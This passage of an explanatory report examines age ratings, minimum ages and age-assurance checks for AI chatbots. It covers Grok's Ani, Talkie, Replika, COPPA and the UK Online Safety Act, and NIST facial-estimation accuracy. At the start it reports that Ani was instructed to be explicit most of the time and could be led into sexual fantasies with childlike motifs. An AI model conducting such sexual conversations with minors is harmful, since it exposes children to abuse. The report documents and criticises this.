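xAI's own instructions for Ani are hard to square with that. After repeated use, according to Daily Citizen, they tell the character to "be explicit and intimate most of the time". NCOSE reported that Ani's conversations grew steadily more explicit and that she undressed to lingerie. One of its employees also found that she could be led into sexual fantasies with childlike motifs. Grok did not verify its users' ages.

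Unpredictability doesn't excuse this rating. Nobody at xAI could have known Ani's exact words, but the company had written down how the character was supposed to behave. The word "infrequent" could still be defended. If most people used Grok for ordinary questions, it may have been true of the app as a whole, though not for anyone who talked to Ani.

Apple's November 2026 rule on romantic companions removes that defence. A truthful answer about Grok's companion Ani, as it was in 2025, would now give the app an adult rating.

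Whether Grok should have been in the App Store at all was a question of moderation. 9to5Mac compared the app's descriptors with Apple's guideline against "overtly sexual or pornographic material", which applies at every age rating. If Ani's conversations broke that guideline, a higher age rating would not have been enough, and Apple would have had to remove the app or make xAI change the character.

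### Talkie

Talkie lets people talk and role-play with AI characters, many of them romantic and often created by other users. The Chinese company MiniMax launched it in 2023 and runs it through SUBSUP, a subsidiary in Singapore. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally* (2026) gives an estimate of 11 million monthly users across the app and website in October 2026.

Apple removed Talkie from its store worldwide that November, citing sexual content, after reporters from ABC News in Australia and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in the UK asked it for comment. According to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026), parents in Australia and the US had told the reporters about sexually inappropriate and verbally abusive conversations between their children and the app's characters. Thousands of children had reportedly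 used the service.

Accounts differ on when Apple removed Talkie from the App Store. A tracking service cited in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) recorded the app disappearing between 17 and 18 November from all 51 national storefronts that carried it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026), published on Thursday 26 November, says it happened on Wednesday. The earlier date seems more likely because it rests on direct observation of the storefronts.

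Talkie was rated 18+ on Apple's App Store at the time. The US listing showed that rating in March 2026, and press reports after the app's removal also give it. Reports conflict on the Google Play rating. ChinaTechNews and Prokerala give 18+, but Kowalski (2026), in *Apple Pulls Talkie From the App Store*, found that the US Google Play listing was still rated Teen on 28 November.

Both could be correct, because Google's labels vary by country. Teen is an American label, while in Australia, where ABC News is based, a chatbot can be rated 18+. In that case, the same answers probably produced an adult rating in one country and a teenage rating in another. Or the reports may have assumed that Apple's rating applied to both stores.

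Talkie's own minimum age was below 18. ChinaTechNews puts it at 14 or 16, depending on the country, and eSafety's *Talkie*, a guide for Australian families, gives 16.

| | Age for Talkie in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 18+ |
| Google Play, United States | Teen (13 and over) |
| Google Play, other countries, according to press reports | 18+ |
| Minimum age in Australia | 16 |
| Minimum age elsewhere | 14 or 16 |

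Talkie Lab therefore had the highest age rating available on Apple's store, but the rest of its listing was much less helpful. In June 2026, Apple App Store's *Talkie Lab* page listed only "Loot Boxes" and "Messaging and Chat" as content or features, with no descriptor for sexual content, suggestive themes or profanity. SUBSUP called the app "Talkie Lab - AI Playground" and described it as a set of AI tools for creative work, without mentioning companions or romance. Two years earlier, Apple App Store's *Talkie* page, for an app from the same developer, showed a 17+ rating and openly invited users to craft an "ideal companion". A parent reading the 2026 page would have known that the app was for adults but might well have thought the rating was a formality.

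The 2026 page also listed age assurance among the app's controls. But according to ChinaTechNews, child-safety advocates called Talkie's age checks lax because users could simply state their own age.

Talkie's 18+ rating for iPhone users was correct but did not protect children. Either no control acted on the rating, the phone had the wrong age for the child, or the child used the website. On US Google Play, by contrast, the rating itself was a problem, because a parental control set to Teen would have allowed the app.

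Apple removed the app for a reason unrelated to its rating. MWM's *Talkie Lab* page dates the app's first release to 11 February 2025, so it was on sale for about 21 months, during which Apple's reviewers had updates to review. Apple acted only when reporters put their findings to it, although there had already been public warnings. The parental-control company Bark had told parents that Talkie offered sexual chats and that its Teenager Mode, which restricts searching and explicit content, could not guarantee that a child would avoid harmful ones. The Herald Sun had reported a role-play about a teacher sexually abusing a student.

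The parents and reporters also objected to more than sexual content. A Brisbane mother whose 12-year-old daughter had used Talkie told ChannelNews that the app "grooms and degrades a child without producing explicit content" (*Brisbane Mother Demands AI Crackdown After 12-Year-Old Daughter Exposed To 'Self-Harm' Chatbots*). According to company documents that the reporters saw, average use of Talkie and its Chinese counterpart was more than 70 minutes a day. Faisal writes that the documents also showed a design meant to deepen users' emotional bonds. If MiniMax removed only the sexual content, Apple's stated reason for keeping Talkie out of the store would no longer apply.

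After the removal, children who had already installed Talkie on their iPhones could still use it, and the website stayed open. The app also remained on Google Play, where people had downloaded it more than 50 million times.

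## Declared audiences and declared ages

Talkie had a minimum age, but a child could get past it by giving a false age. Many chatbot companies have likewise relied on their own statement of who the product is for and on users' statements of their age. Both the company and the user can gain from an inaccurate answer.

### Minimum ages for six chatbots

This table lists the minimum ages and store ratings of six chatbots. The dates in brackets show when that age appeared in the terms or store listing.

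| Chatbot | Minimum age | Store ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13, or the national age of consent if higher; parental permission under 18 (Europe and UK, September 2026) | Apple 13+ (June 2026); Google Play Teen (January 2026) |
| Claude | 18 (July 2026) | Apple 18+ (March 2026); Google Play Teen (June 2026) |
| Gemini | 13 in most countries, 14 to 16 in some (undated); younger in some countries on a supervised account (July 2026) | Apple 13+ (June 2026) |
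| Meta AI | 13 (undated) | Apple 13+ (May 2026) |
| Character.AI | 13; 16 in the UK and European Economic Area (May 2026) | Apple 18+ (May 2026); Google Play Teen (May 2026) |
| Replika | 18 (April 2025) | Apple 18+ (June 2026); Google Play Teen (undated) |

The two adult limits come from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Replika's *Privacy Policy*, which addresses users 18 or older. A limit of 13 is common elsewhere because the main US law on children's online privacy covers children under 13. European countries each set an age between 13 and 16 at which a child can consent to an online service's use of personal data.

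OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also tell users under 18 to get a parent's permission and read the terms with them, but include no way to confirm that they have. By contrast, a child too young to manage a Google account can use Gemini only after a parent turns it on through Family Link, Google's parental-control app. Google does not offer this option in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

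Meta AI's minimum age matters less than it seems. Meta has built the chatbot into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so teenagers who use those apps already have it, as Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* points out. The age that matters for them is probably the one they gave when they joined Instagram, perhaps years earlier.

An 18+ rating on a chatbot may reflect the company's policy more than the app's content. The App Store's *Claude by Anthropic* listing marks six kinds of content as infrequent, among them profanity, drug references and sexual content. The App Store's *Google Gemini* listing includes all six and adds violence and horror, yet Gemini is rated 13+ and Claude 18+. The difference almost certainly comes from Anthropic's terms, because Apple requires an app's rating to match the minimum age in its terms. Google has no such rule, which would explain why Google Play's *Claude by Anthropic*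 listing shows Teen even though no one under 18 may use the product.

Character.AI seems to have chosen its app's 18+ rating voluntarily. Everything the company declares to Apple about the app also appears on the listing of at least one of ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, all of which are rated 13+. Character.AI's terms don't require 18+ either, so the most likely reason is the company's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s.

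### Why both sides have reasons to be inaccurate

A company can avoid legal duties by declaring an older audience. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), for instance, requires covered companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and a chatbot collects whatever a child types into it. A company whose terms exclude children can argue that it has no legal duties to them. If it never checks ages, it may also keep children as users. Declaring an audience takes almost no effort, so the declaration is weak evidence of who uses the product.

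Asking users their age can put a company in a worse legal position than never asking. If a user answers "11", the company can no longer say that it didn't know it had a child on its service.

Some companies do enforce an adult limit. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the Claude mobile app blocks users whom the app store identifies as under 18 in certain US states. The store sends the app an age signal, a message giving the user's age band. Otherwise, as Common Sense Media notes, Claude depends on users to report their own age, although relatively few teenagers say they use it directly.

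A child can open a chatbot in seconds by entering an earlier birth year, but may then lose protections inside the product. Google applies extra filters for signed-in minors, which are meant, among other things, to stop Gemini from claiming to be a person or to have human emotions. A 12-year-old whose account has an adult's birth date would presumably not get these filters.

The effect of a false birth date also changes as the child grows up. Suppose an 8-year-old claims to be 13 only to meet a service's minimum age. The age on the account will stay five years ahead of the child's real age, so the service will treat the child as an adult at 13.

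### How many children misstate their age

The best figures on declared ages come from social media, not chatbots. In 2022 the research firm Yonder surveyed about 1,000 social media users aged 8 to 17 for Ofcom. Among those with their own profile, 32% had an account age of 18 or over. The figure was 23% among children aged 8 to 12. Ofcom's estimate for all 8- to 17-year-olds had fallen to 22% by 2024.

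These surveys depend on children remembering and admitting what they entered, so the true figures could be higher. The figures for chatbots could be higher or lower. Many children have less to gain from lying about their age if an assistant's minimum age is 13 than if it is 18, and some chatbots don't require an account.

Parents often help their children lie about their age. danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai and colleagues surveyed 1,007 US parents of children aged 10 to 14 for *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (2011). Of the parents of 12-year-olds, 55% said their child had a Facebook account, although the minimum age was 13. Most of these parents had known when the child joined, and about three-quarters had helped create the account. Some had evidently decided that the company's limit was wrong for their child. The study is old and covers a single service, but it weakens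 the assumption that a parent's involvement makes a declared age true.

App reviews show how age rules go wrong in practice, though not how often. Nirmani, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Age Matters*, started with seven million reviews of 70 popular Android apps and searched them for words such as "kid", "underage" and "senior". They took a sample of the matches, removed very short reviews and read the remaining 4,163. Of these, 1,429 were about age, and 248 of those concerned age verification or barriers to access:

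| Subject of the review | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Technical faults in age checks and restrictions | 132 |
| Inability to control or correct age settings | 52 |
| Limits that seemed too strict or unnecessary | 47 |
| Gaps in parental controls | 17 |

Most of these complaints are about obstacles. One user entered a birth date and was classed as a child and locked out, despite being over 13. Another could not correct a birth date entered by mistake. Reviews about children who lie about their age appear under a separate heading, "risks for minors", which covers 80 reviews. One reviewer who had used an app for four years complained that young children gave false ages and posted inappropriate material.

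The 248 reviews show that a typed birth date can shut out people who are old enough, so self-declaration can produce errors that people usually associate with stricter checks. The reviews cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because people who get through an age screen without trouble rarely write about it, and a child who has lied successfully has good reason to keep quiet. The 70 apps were also not selected for being chatbots.

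### When a declaration counts in law

COPPA applies to a company if its service is **directed to children** under 13, or if the company has **actual knowledge** that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, looks at a service as a whole to decide whether it is directed to children. It considers the subject matter, language, music, animated characters and advertising, along with evidence about the actual and intended audience. The company's declared audience is part of that evidence but isn't decisive. In 2025 the FTC amended its rule to add examples of relevant evidence, including marketing plans and user reviews. A review saying that many 10-year-olds use an app could therefore count against a company that says all its users are teenagers.

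If children are the main audience, the company must treat every user as a child. If they are only a secondary audience, it may first ask users their age and apply child protections only to those who give an age under 13.

A service for a general audience has duties only towards children it actually knows about. It gains that knowledge if it asks for a birth date and the user enters one that makes them 12. It has no duty to investigate users' ages, and the FTC's guidance allows it to rely on the age a user enters, so the company is protected if a child lies about their age.

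The UK test in the Online Safety Act 2023 is whether a service is **likely to be accessed by children**, and here a child is anyone under 18. For a service that the Act covers, the provider has to answer two questions:

1. Can children access the service? The provider may answer no only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. The Act states that self-declaration alone is neither.
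2. If they can, does the service have a significant number of child users, or is it of a kind likely to attract them? The first half of this question depends on who actually uses the service, not on whom the provider intended it for.

Under this test, a clause that bars under-18s has almost no legal effect on its own. But the Act does not define "significant" numerically, so a provider with a few child users may be unsure how the test applies to it.

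The tests give quite different results for three hypothetical products.

| Product | Directed to children under 13? | Actual knowledge of a child under 13? | Likely to be accessed by under-18s in the UK? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app for adults, with cartoon characters | Probably not, if its themes and advertising are adult | Not from a false adult birth date | Probably |
| Homework assistant | Yes for primary-school work; perhaps not for older pupils | Yes, once a user gives an age under 13 | Yes |
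| General-purpose assistant whose user mentions being in eighth grade | Probably not | Usually not, because the user is probably 13 or 14 | Yes, even without the remark |

The companion app's cartoon characters are a reason to regard it as directed to children, but plenty of animation is for adults. If the characters flirt and the company advertises to adults, the FTC would probably not find the app directed to children under 13. An 18+ clause would be much less convincing if the characters came from a television programme for 7-year-olds. In the UK the company would have to consider who actually uses the app, and the reports about Talkie suggest that such an app may well attract children.

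A company that offers homework help with times tables cannot avoid COPPA by putting a minimum age of 13 in its terms, because the product itself is clearly meant for young children. A calculus assistant is a harder case because most of its users will be 13 or older, and so outside COPPA, but many will be under 18, and so children under the UK Act.

**The eighth-grader.** Pupils in the eighth grade of a US school are usually 13 or 14, so COPPA would not protect this user even if the company's chief executive had read the message. A sixth-grader, who is usually 11 or 12, would raise the question that matters for chatbots: does a company know what a user has told its software? The FTC's guidance on forums suggests that a company may have actual knowledge if an employee sees a child's post or someone reports it. A chatbot's reply about sixth grade does not prove that anyone at the company knew.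 But if the company also runs a system that infers ages from conversations and labels the account as a child's, it would struggle to plead ignorance. (State laws on companion chatbots set their own standards of knowledge.)

The UK test would not depend on this user's remark. Most UK children who go online use chatbots, so the provider of a popular assistant could not plausibly claim to have few child users.

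Critics of the actual-knowledge standard object that it rewards companies for not finding out whether their users are children. Its defenders can reply that if companies were liable for what they ought to have known, they would have to collect everyone's age or study what users write. Both are right about the incentives, and the choice depends on how much monitoring of adults is acceptable to find the children among them. The UK test removes the reward for ignorance but pushes companies towards checking adults.

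### Italy's action against Replika

Excluding minors from Replika did not exempt Luka, the US company behind it, from European data protection law, which protects users of every age.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked Replika on 2 February 2023. It suspended the block that June, subject to conditions, and on 10 April 2025 decided to fine Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. According to *AI*, the Garante's press release announcing the fine on 19 May 2025, Luka had said at the time of the block that minors were not among its potential users, but it had no mechanism to verify age, either at registration or during use. Luka later introduced one, but the Garante's technical assessments found it still deficient in several respects.

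The Garante fined Luka for lacking age checks, failing to identify a legal basis for its use of personal data, and publishing an inadequate privacy policy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*, the policy referred vaguely to contract, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which applied to which use of data. The Garante announced a single total, which doesn't show how much of the fine was for the missing age checks.

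The Garante ordered Luka to make its data processing comply with the law and opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. According to a note on the press release, an appeal is pending. The Garante will not apply the additional penalty of publishing the order until a court rules on the appeal.

The declared audience made Luka's position harder to defend. A company that says it excludes minors admits that they should not be using its product, and Luka had done nothing to find out whether they were. The press release does not specify what would have been enough, so it is unclear whether a typed birth date could satisfy the Garante for a less intimate product.

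### The case for self-declaration

Self-declaration is cheap to build and collects very little information. Users don't have to show a passport or their face, and the company has no copies of identity documents that could be stolen. Adults without documents can still use the service. Nirmani and colleagues want stronger verification but accept that methods such as document uploads and biometric analysis cost more and raise greater privacy concerns.

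Relying on self-declared ages works for some children. In the 2022 survey, about two-thirds of the 8-to-17-year-olds with a social media profile did not have an adult account age. Some had still overstated their age, but a service that gave safer settings to accounts under 18 would have reached most of these children without checking documents.

Whether that is enough depends on the risk. Let *s* be the share of users who are minors, *m* the share of those minors who pass as adults by misstating their age, and *r* the share of the misstatements that a real check would catch. If each one caught prevents harm *h*, and the check costs *c* per user in money, time and lost privacy, the check is worth having when

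*s* × *m* × *r* × *h* > *c*.

If *s* is 10%, *m* is 30% and *r* is 80%, all invented values, their product is 0.024, so the harm prevented per child would have to be about 42 times the cost of checking one user. A spelling tutor would be unlikely to meet that condition. A companion that engages in sexual role-play might meet it easily, since the harm to a 12-year-old could be severe.

The share of minors who misstate their age varies between products, however, which is the main weakness in the case for self-declaration. Children have little reason to lie to a spelling tutor that treats everybody alike, but a strong reason to lie to an app that admits only adults. If *m* rises to 90% in the example, the check becomes worthwhile at about 14 times its cost, even before counting the greater harm. Self-declaration is therefore least reliable on the products where a mistake would do the most harm.

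A strict age limit also makes declared ages useless as evidence of how many minors use a service. If an app asks for a birth date and rejects everyone under 18, the only minors who can register are those who give an adult birth date, so the company's records will show no minors regardless of how many use the app.

Teenagers have less reason to lie about their age if an app admits them to a restricted version. Nirmani and colleagues similarly recommend tiered access or parental approval near the age limit instead of a hard cutoff at 13. A 15-year-old who can get homework help with their real birth date may not bother to enter a false one, but one who wants a romantic companion probably will.

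## How age checks work and how often they err

A service can check users' ages in three ways instead of taking their word for it, and regulators call all three age assurance. Age verification uses a record of the birth date, such as a passport or a bank's files. Age estimation uses a physical feature, usually the face. Age inference is a guess based on what the user does or writes on the service. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, a March 2026 review by Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, adds parental control and consent as a further approach.

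The best measurements of the accuracy of age checks come from tests on government photographs and from preparations for the UK's planned ban on social media for under-16s. Chatbot companies may get worse results because their users photograph themselves at home in varied light, and some have a reason to cheat.

### Checks against a record

Matching an identity document to a selfie takes four steps.

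1. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or other photo ID.
2. Software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery.
3. The user takes a selfie, and face recognition software compares it with the photo on the document.
4. If the faces match, the checking company tells the chatbot provider whether the user is old enough.

A specialist firm usually runs the check. It sees the user's name, birth date, document and face, while the provider may receive only a yes or no. This method collects more data than any other, but the birth date comes from the state and is almost always right. About 94% of UK residents aged 16 and over have a passport or a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), a news report by VPNLab.io. A child can get past the check with a forged document, the ID of an older sibling who looks similar, or the help of a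 willing adult.

Liveness detection is software that tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some versions ask the user to turn their head, and others look for traces of a printed photo, a mask or a screen. Without it, a child could pass the check by holding up a picture of an adult. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that some services had left it out, although Ofcom's guidance calls for it. Liveness detection doesn't establish whether the person in front of the camera is the one who will use the account, so an older brother can still take the check for a younger one.

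Banks can confirm a customer's age through open banking, a system for sharing account data with the customer's consent. The user logs in to their bank, which confirms the age it has on file. The provider doesn't need to see any transactions. About 90% of British 16- and 17-year-olds have a bank account, so most of them can use this method. A child would need an adult's login to get around it.

A credit card check relies on the fact that UK banks issue credit cards only to adults, so a valid card suggests an adult user. The payment company sees the card number, and the card issuer confirms that the card is genuine. Many adults don't have a credit card, and a child could borrow a parent's.

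A digital identity service lets users prove their age once, normally with a document, and keep the result in an app. The app can then tell each provider that the user is over 18 without revealing a name or birth date. The system's design determines whether the identity company learns which services a person visits. Lueks and colleagues distinguish systems that carry out the check online from those in which the user's device or a stored credential supplies the answer. People without the original document may be unable to set up the app, and a child who can unlock a parent's phone may be able to use the parent's proof of age.

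UK mobile operators block adult websites by default and lift the block for customers who prove they are adults. In a mobile operator check, the user enters a phone number and the operator reports whether the block is off. The operator may therefore learn that the customer wants to use an age-restricted service. The method doesn't work for people with foreign numbers, and it wrongly identifies a child as an adult if a parent has lifted the block on a phone that the child uses. In an email check, a company looks up where else the user's email address appears. An address registered with a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult, but a new address provides no evidence of age.

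### Faces and behaviour

In facial age estimation, the user looks into a camera and software estimates their age. Developers train the software on photographs of people whose ages they know. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software doesn't need to identify the user and can delete the photo straight afterwards. If the software runs on the phone, the photo doesn't have to be sent to the provider. The method suits people without documents, but it requires a camera and can misjudge the age of an honest user. Children can also try to get around it with make-up or another person's face.

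Age inference usually has two stages, according to *Age assurance Ofcom publishes report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The service asks for the user's age, and a model then estimates from their activity whether they are likely to be a child or an adult. OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT is a form of age inference. The provider collects no new documents, but it has to analyse material that may be much more private than a birth date, because people confide in chatbots.

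Inference has little data to use when an account is new, and none when people use a chatbot without signing in. A child can therefore avoid it by opening another account. It can also mistake adults for children. For example, a primary school teacher who asks for help with spelling exercises may look like a pupil. Ofcom has not put inference on its list of methods that can be highly effective, and in its July report it expressed serious doubts about some of the models in use. In *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott*, written for Ofcom in June, Griffiths (2026) found too little evidence that inference could enforce a ban for under-16s effectively while protecting privacy.

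All of these methods except inference establish only the age of whoever takes the check. On a shared family tablet, somebody else may open the chatbot an hour later. According to Lueks and colleagues, German law addresses this problem for hardcore pornography by requiring providers to identify each user reliably and then authenticate them every time they return.

### The four UK criteria

The UK's Online Safety Act requires some services to use highly effective age assurance. Ofcom judges a method by four criteria, and its *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* is meant to help providers apply them.

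- **Technical accuracy** is how well the method determines users' ages under test conditions.
- **Robustness** is how well it works in real use, including when children try to get around it.
- **Reliability** means that the method gives consistent results and draws on trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness** means that it avoids or minimises bias against particular groups.

A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. A credit card check is technically accurate, because the cardholder is an adult, but it isn't robust if children can easily borrow the card. Ofcom has not set a numerical pass mark for any of the four criteria, so a provider can't show that it complies just by quoting an error rate.

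The European Commission uses some of the same words differently in its guidelines. According to Lueks and colleagues, "reliability" means working consistently in real conditions, and "robustness" means resistance to circumvention. A company that advertises its age check as reliable may therefore be making different claims in the UK and the EU. The Commission adds that a method should not be intrusive, and that a provider should choose the least intrusive of equally effective methods.

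### Two kinds of error

An age check can err by accepting a minor as an adult or by treating an adult as a minor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the first error a false positive and the second a false negative, where "positive" means old enough.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age check wrongly accepts 5% of the minors and wrongly rejects 10% of the adults.

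| | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 810,000 | 90,000 |

The check catches 95% of the minors, but only about 51% of the people it treats as minors are minors (95,000 of 185,000). Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a modest error rate among adults misclassifies 90,000 of them.

The result depends heavily on who uses the service. If *q* is the share of users who are minors, *a* the share of minors whom the check accepts, and *b* the share of adults whom it rejects, then the share of rejected users who really are minors is

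*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*b*].

With the same error rates, the share of users flagged as minors who really are minors is 80% on a service where minors make up 30% of users, but only 16% where they make up 2%. If an accountancy chatbot with few young users ran the same check as a homework app, most of the people it flagged would be adults.

A provider can offer rejected users a second check, for example with photo ID. If 6% of the 90,000 rejected adults have no passport or driving licence, as in the UK population aged 16 and over, the number of adults shut out falls from 90,000 to 5,400. If 3% (an invented figure) of the 95,000 rejected minors pass the second check with somebody else's document, another 2,850 minors get through, and their total rises from 5,000 to 7,850.

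### What a challenge age does

Facial age estimation is least useful close to the legal age. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that NIST measured an average error of 3.08 years. If errors average 3 years and follow a bell curve centred on the true age, a user aged seventeen and a half has about a 45% chance of getting into a service that accepts everybody who appears to be 18 or over.

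A challenge age is an estimation threshold set above the legal age, as when some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID before selling them alcohol. With a challenge age of 25, the same seventeen-and-a-half-year-old has only about a 2% chance of passing.

An age threshold of 25 mainly burdens young adults. Even error-free software would send every 18- to 24-year-old to another check, because they are under 25. If half of a chatbot's adult users were in that age group, half of its adults would need a document, a bank login or some other proof. Facial estimation then mainly helps people who are clearly older, while most young adults still have to use the more intrusive methods it was supposed to spare them.

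### How accurate facial estimation is

NIST runs a continuing test of facial age estimation software. Hanaoka and colleagues used about eleven million photographs from US visa applications in Mexico, border crossings, immigration offices and police arrests. By August 2025 they had results for 33 versions of software from different developers. With a challenge age of 25, the software accepted between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds in the immigration-office photographs, depending on the version. A parent or regulator who knows that a provider uses facial age estimation, but not which software, therefore knows very little about how often its checks err.

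These are the results for five of the products. The last column gives every year of age from 18 to 71 the same weight.

| Developer | Average error, ages 18 to 24 | 14-year-olds accepted | 17-year-olds accepted | 18-year-olds sent to another check | All adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 2.2 years | 0.1% | 2.4% | 96.0% | 12.6% |
| Innovatrics (version 001) | 2.3 years | 0.7% | 4.8% | 93.5% | 12.1% |
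| Cognitec | 2.5 years | 0.3% | 2.7% | 95.6% | 13.9% |
| Yoti (version 003) | 3.3 years | 1.0% | 6.7% | 91.3% | 9.2% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 5.9 years | 24.6% | 52.2% | 41.0% | 4.8% |

Average error is a poor guide to how well the software keeps minors out. Innovatrics had a slightly smaller average error than Cognitec but accepted nearly twice as many 17-year-olds. The average counts estimating an 18-year-old to be 15 the same as estimating a 17-year-old to be 20, and it doesn't show how often the software overestimates a minor's age so badly that the estimate exceeds 25.

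A low figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean the software is accurate, either. Seven of the 54 ages from 18 to 71 are below 25, so perfect software would send 13.0% of these adults to another check. Hangzhuo AIlu's product sends only 4.8% because it estimates that many people under 25, including half of the 17-year-olds, are 25 or older.

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 shows how one error replaces the other. Applied to the service with 1,000,000 users, and assuming that its minors are spread evenly over ages 14 to 17 and its adults over ages 18 to 71, NIST's figures give these results:

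| | Minors accepted | Adults sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
| Regula, challenge age 25 | 1,025 | 113,400 |
| Regula, challenge age 28 | 250 | 171,000 |
| Yoti, challenge age 25 | 3,325 | 82,800 |
| Yoti, challenge age 28 | 925 | 136,800 |

With Yoti's software, the higher threshold keeps out 2,400 more minors and sends 54,000 more adults to another check, or about 23 adults for each minor. With Regula's software, the ratio is about 74 adults for each minor, because fewer minors passed at the lower threshold. Switching to better software affects fewer adults than raising the threshold. Regula's software with a threshold of 25 accepts almost as few minors as Yoti's with a threshold of 28, and it sends 23,400 fewer adults to another check.

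Age checks may be less accurate in actual services than in these tests. The immigration-office photographs came from standardised equipment. On border photographs, which officials took with a webcam, the average error for ages 18 to 24 rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years for Yoti's software and from 3.4 to 5.6 years for Jumio's, though it barely changed for some other products. Hanaoka and colleagues also did not test disguises, cosmetics or other attempts to fool the camera.

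The tests also did not cover repeated attempts. If a 17-year-old has a 6.7% chance of passing each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 29%. Photographs of the same face tend to produce similar estimates, so the real figure is probably lower, but a provider that allows unlimited attempts still weakens its check.

Results have improved since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's update of 15 May 2026, Dermalog's software had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, give or take one percentage point. An earlier Dermalog version had accepted 13.4% of 17-year-olds. The two figures may not cover the same ages, but a provider would need to know which version it was buying. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the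 best algorithm depends*, reports that rankings change with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the threshold, so no single product is best.

### Differences by sex and region of birth

Most of the software accepts underage girls more often than underage boys. In NIST's August 2025 results for ages 14 to 17, 30 of the 33 versions did so at a challenge age of 25. Yoti's version 003 accepted 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

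NIST used region of birth as a proxy for ethnicity and didn't measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues considered recovering skin tone from photographs technically problematic, and they expect software to respond to many other features of a face. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds accepted at a challenge age of 25.

| Developer | Girls born in East Africa | Girls born in Eastern Europe | Boys born in East Africa | Boys born in Eastern Europe |
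|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Innovatrics (version 001) | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Yoti (version 003) | 11% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog (version 001) | 13% | 31% | 10% | 4% |

The larger figures are uncertain by up to about five percentage points, but many of the gaps are wider than that. Innovatrics's overall figure for 17-year-olds is 4.8%, but in one group roughly one girl in six passes. Dermalog's results for girls show the opposite pattern, so darker skin can't be the whole explanation. Because patterns differ between developers, a provider that wants to know whether its check is fair has to test that product on each group.

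The gaps are narrowing. Biometric Update reports that in the May 2026 update, Innovatrics reduced its average error to below 3.5 years for both men and women born in East Africa. In February, ROC's software had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any product, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

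In the same May update, a product from Entrust wrongly turned away 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. If NIST calculated these rates as it did in 2025, with a challenge age of 25, perfect software would turn away 13.0% of both. In that case, the lower figure for women would mean that Entrust's software overestimates the ages of many young women, and it might well make the same mistake with 17-year-old girls.

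### Checking for 16 instead of 18

Much of this evidence concerns a threshold of 18, but some chatbots have a minimum age of 16 in certain countries, and the UK plans to bar under-16s from social media in 2027. Several methods don't work at the lower age. Credit card checks and mobile operators' records can only confirm that someone is an adult, so they can't be used to tell a 16-year-old from a 12-year-old.

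Facial estimation also accepts many children below the age threshold. *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, reports false positive rates of 25% to 73% in age groups under 16, apparently from Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial of 2025. If the software were as likely to guess too high as too low, it would accept a child below the threshold less than half the time, so a rate of 73% means that it systematically overestimated the ages of children in that group.

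The range is wide partly because the groups differ in how close they are to 16. Under the bell curve used above, with an average error of 3 years, software with a threshold of 16 would accept about 25% of children aged 13.5 and 45% of those aged 15.5. These rates apply without a challenge age, so they are not directly comparable with NIST's results at a challenge age of 25.

On 29 October 2026 Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), which the government had requested for the social media ban. Ofcom judged each method by the same four criteria as at 18, but its list shrank from seven methods to four: photo ID matching, digital identity services, banking checks and facial age estimation. According to VPNLab.io, facial estimation is the weakest of these, with errors of a few years around the age of 16, and Ofcom suggests using a challenge age with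 it.

That makes photo ID hard to avoid. A challenge age of 20, for instance, would send most 16- and 17-year-olds to a second check, which would usually require a document. About 150,000 people of that age in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Ofcom thinks that those without valid photo ID will probably have to get some, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. An age limit of 16 could therefore exclude some of the 16-year-olds it is meant to admit, and they may well be teenagers whose families can't easily pay for a passport.

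Ofcom does not recommend age inference as a check at sign-up, but it sees a use for it afterwards, in finding under-16s who got through. Inference suits this later role better because the service has some activity to analyse by then, and a user flagged by mistake can be asked for proof of age instead of being banned immediately. But a child will already have used the service for a while, and on a companion chatbot that may be long enough to have the conversations the age limit was supposed to prevent.

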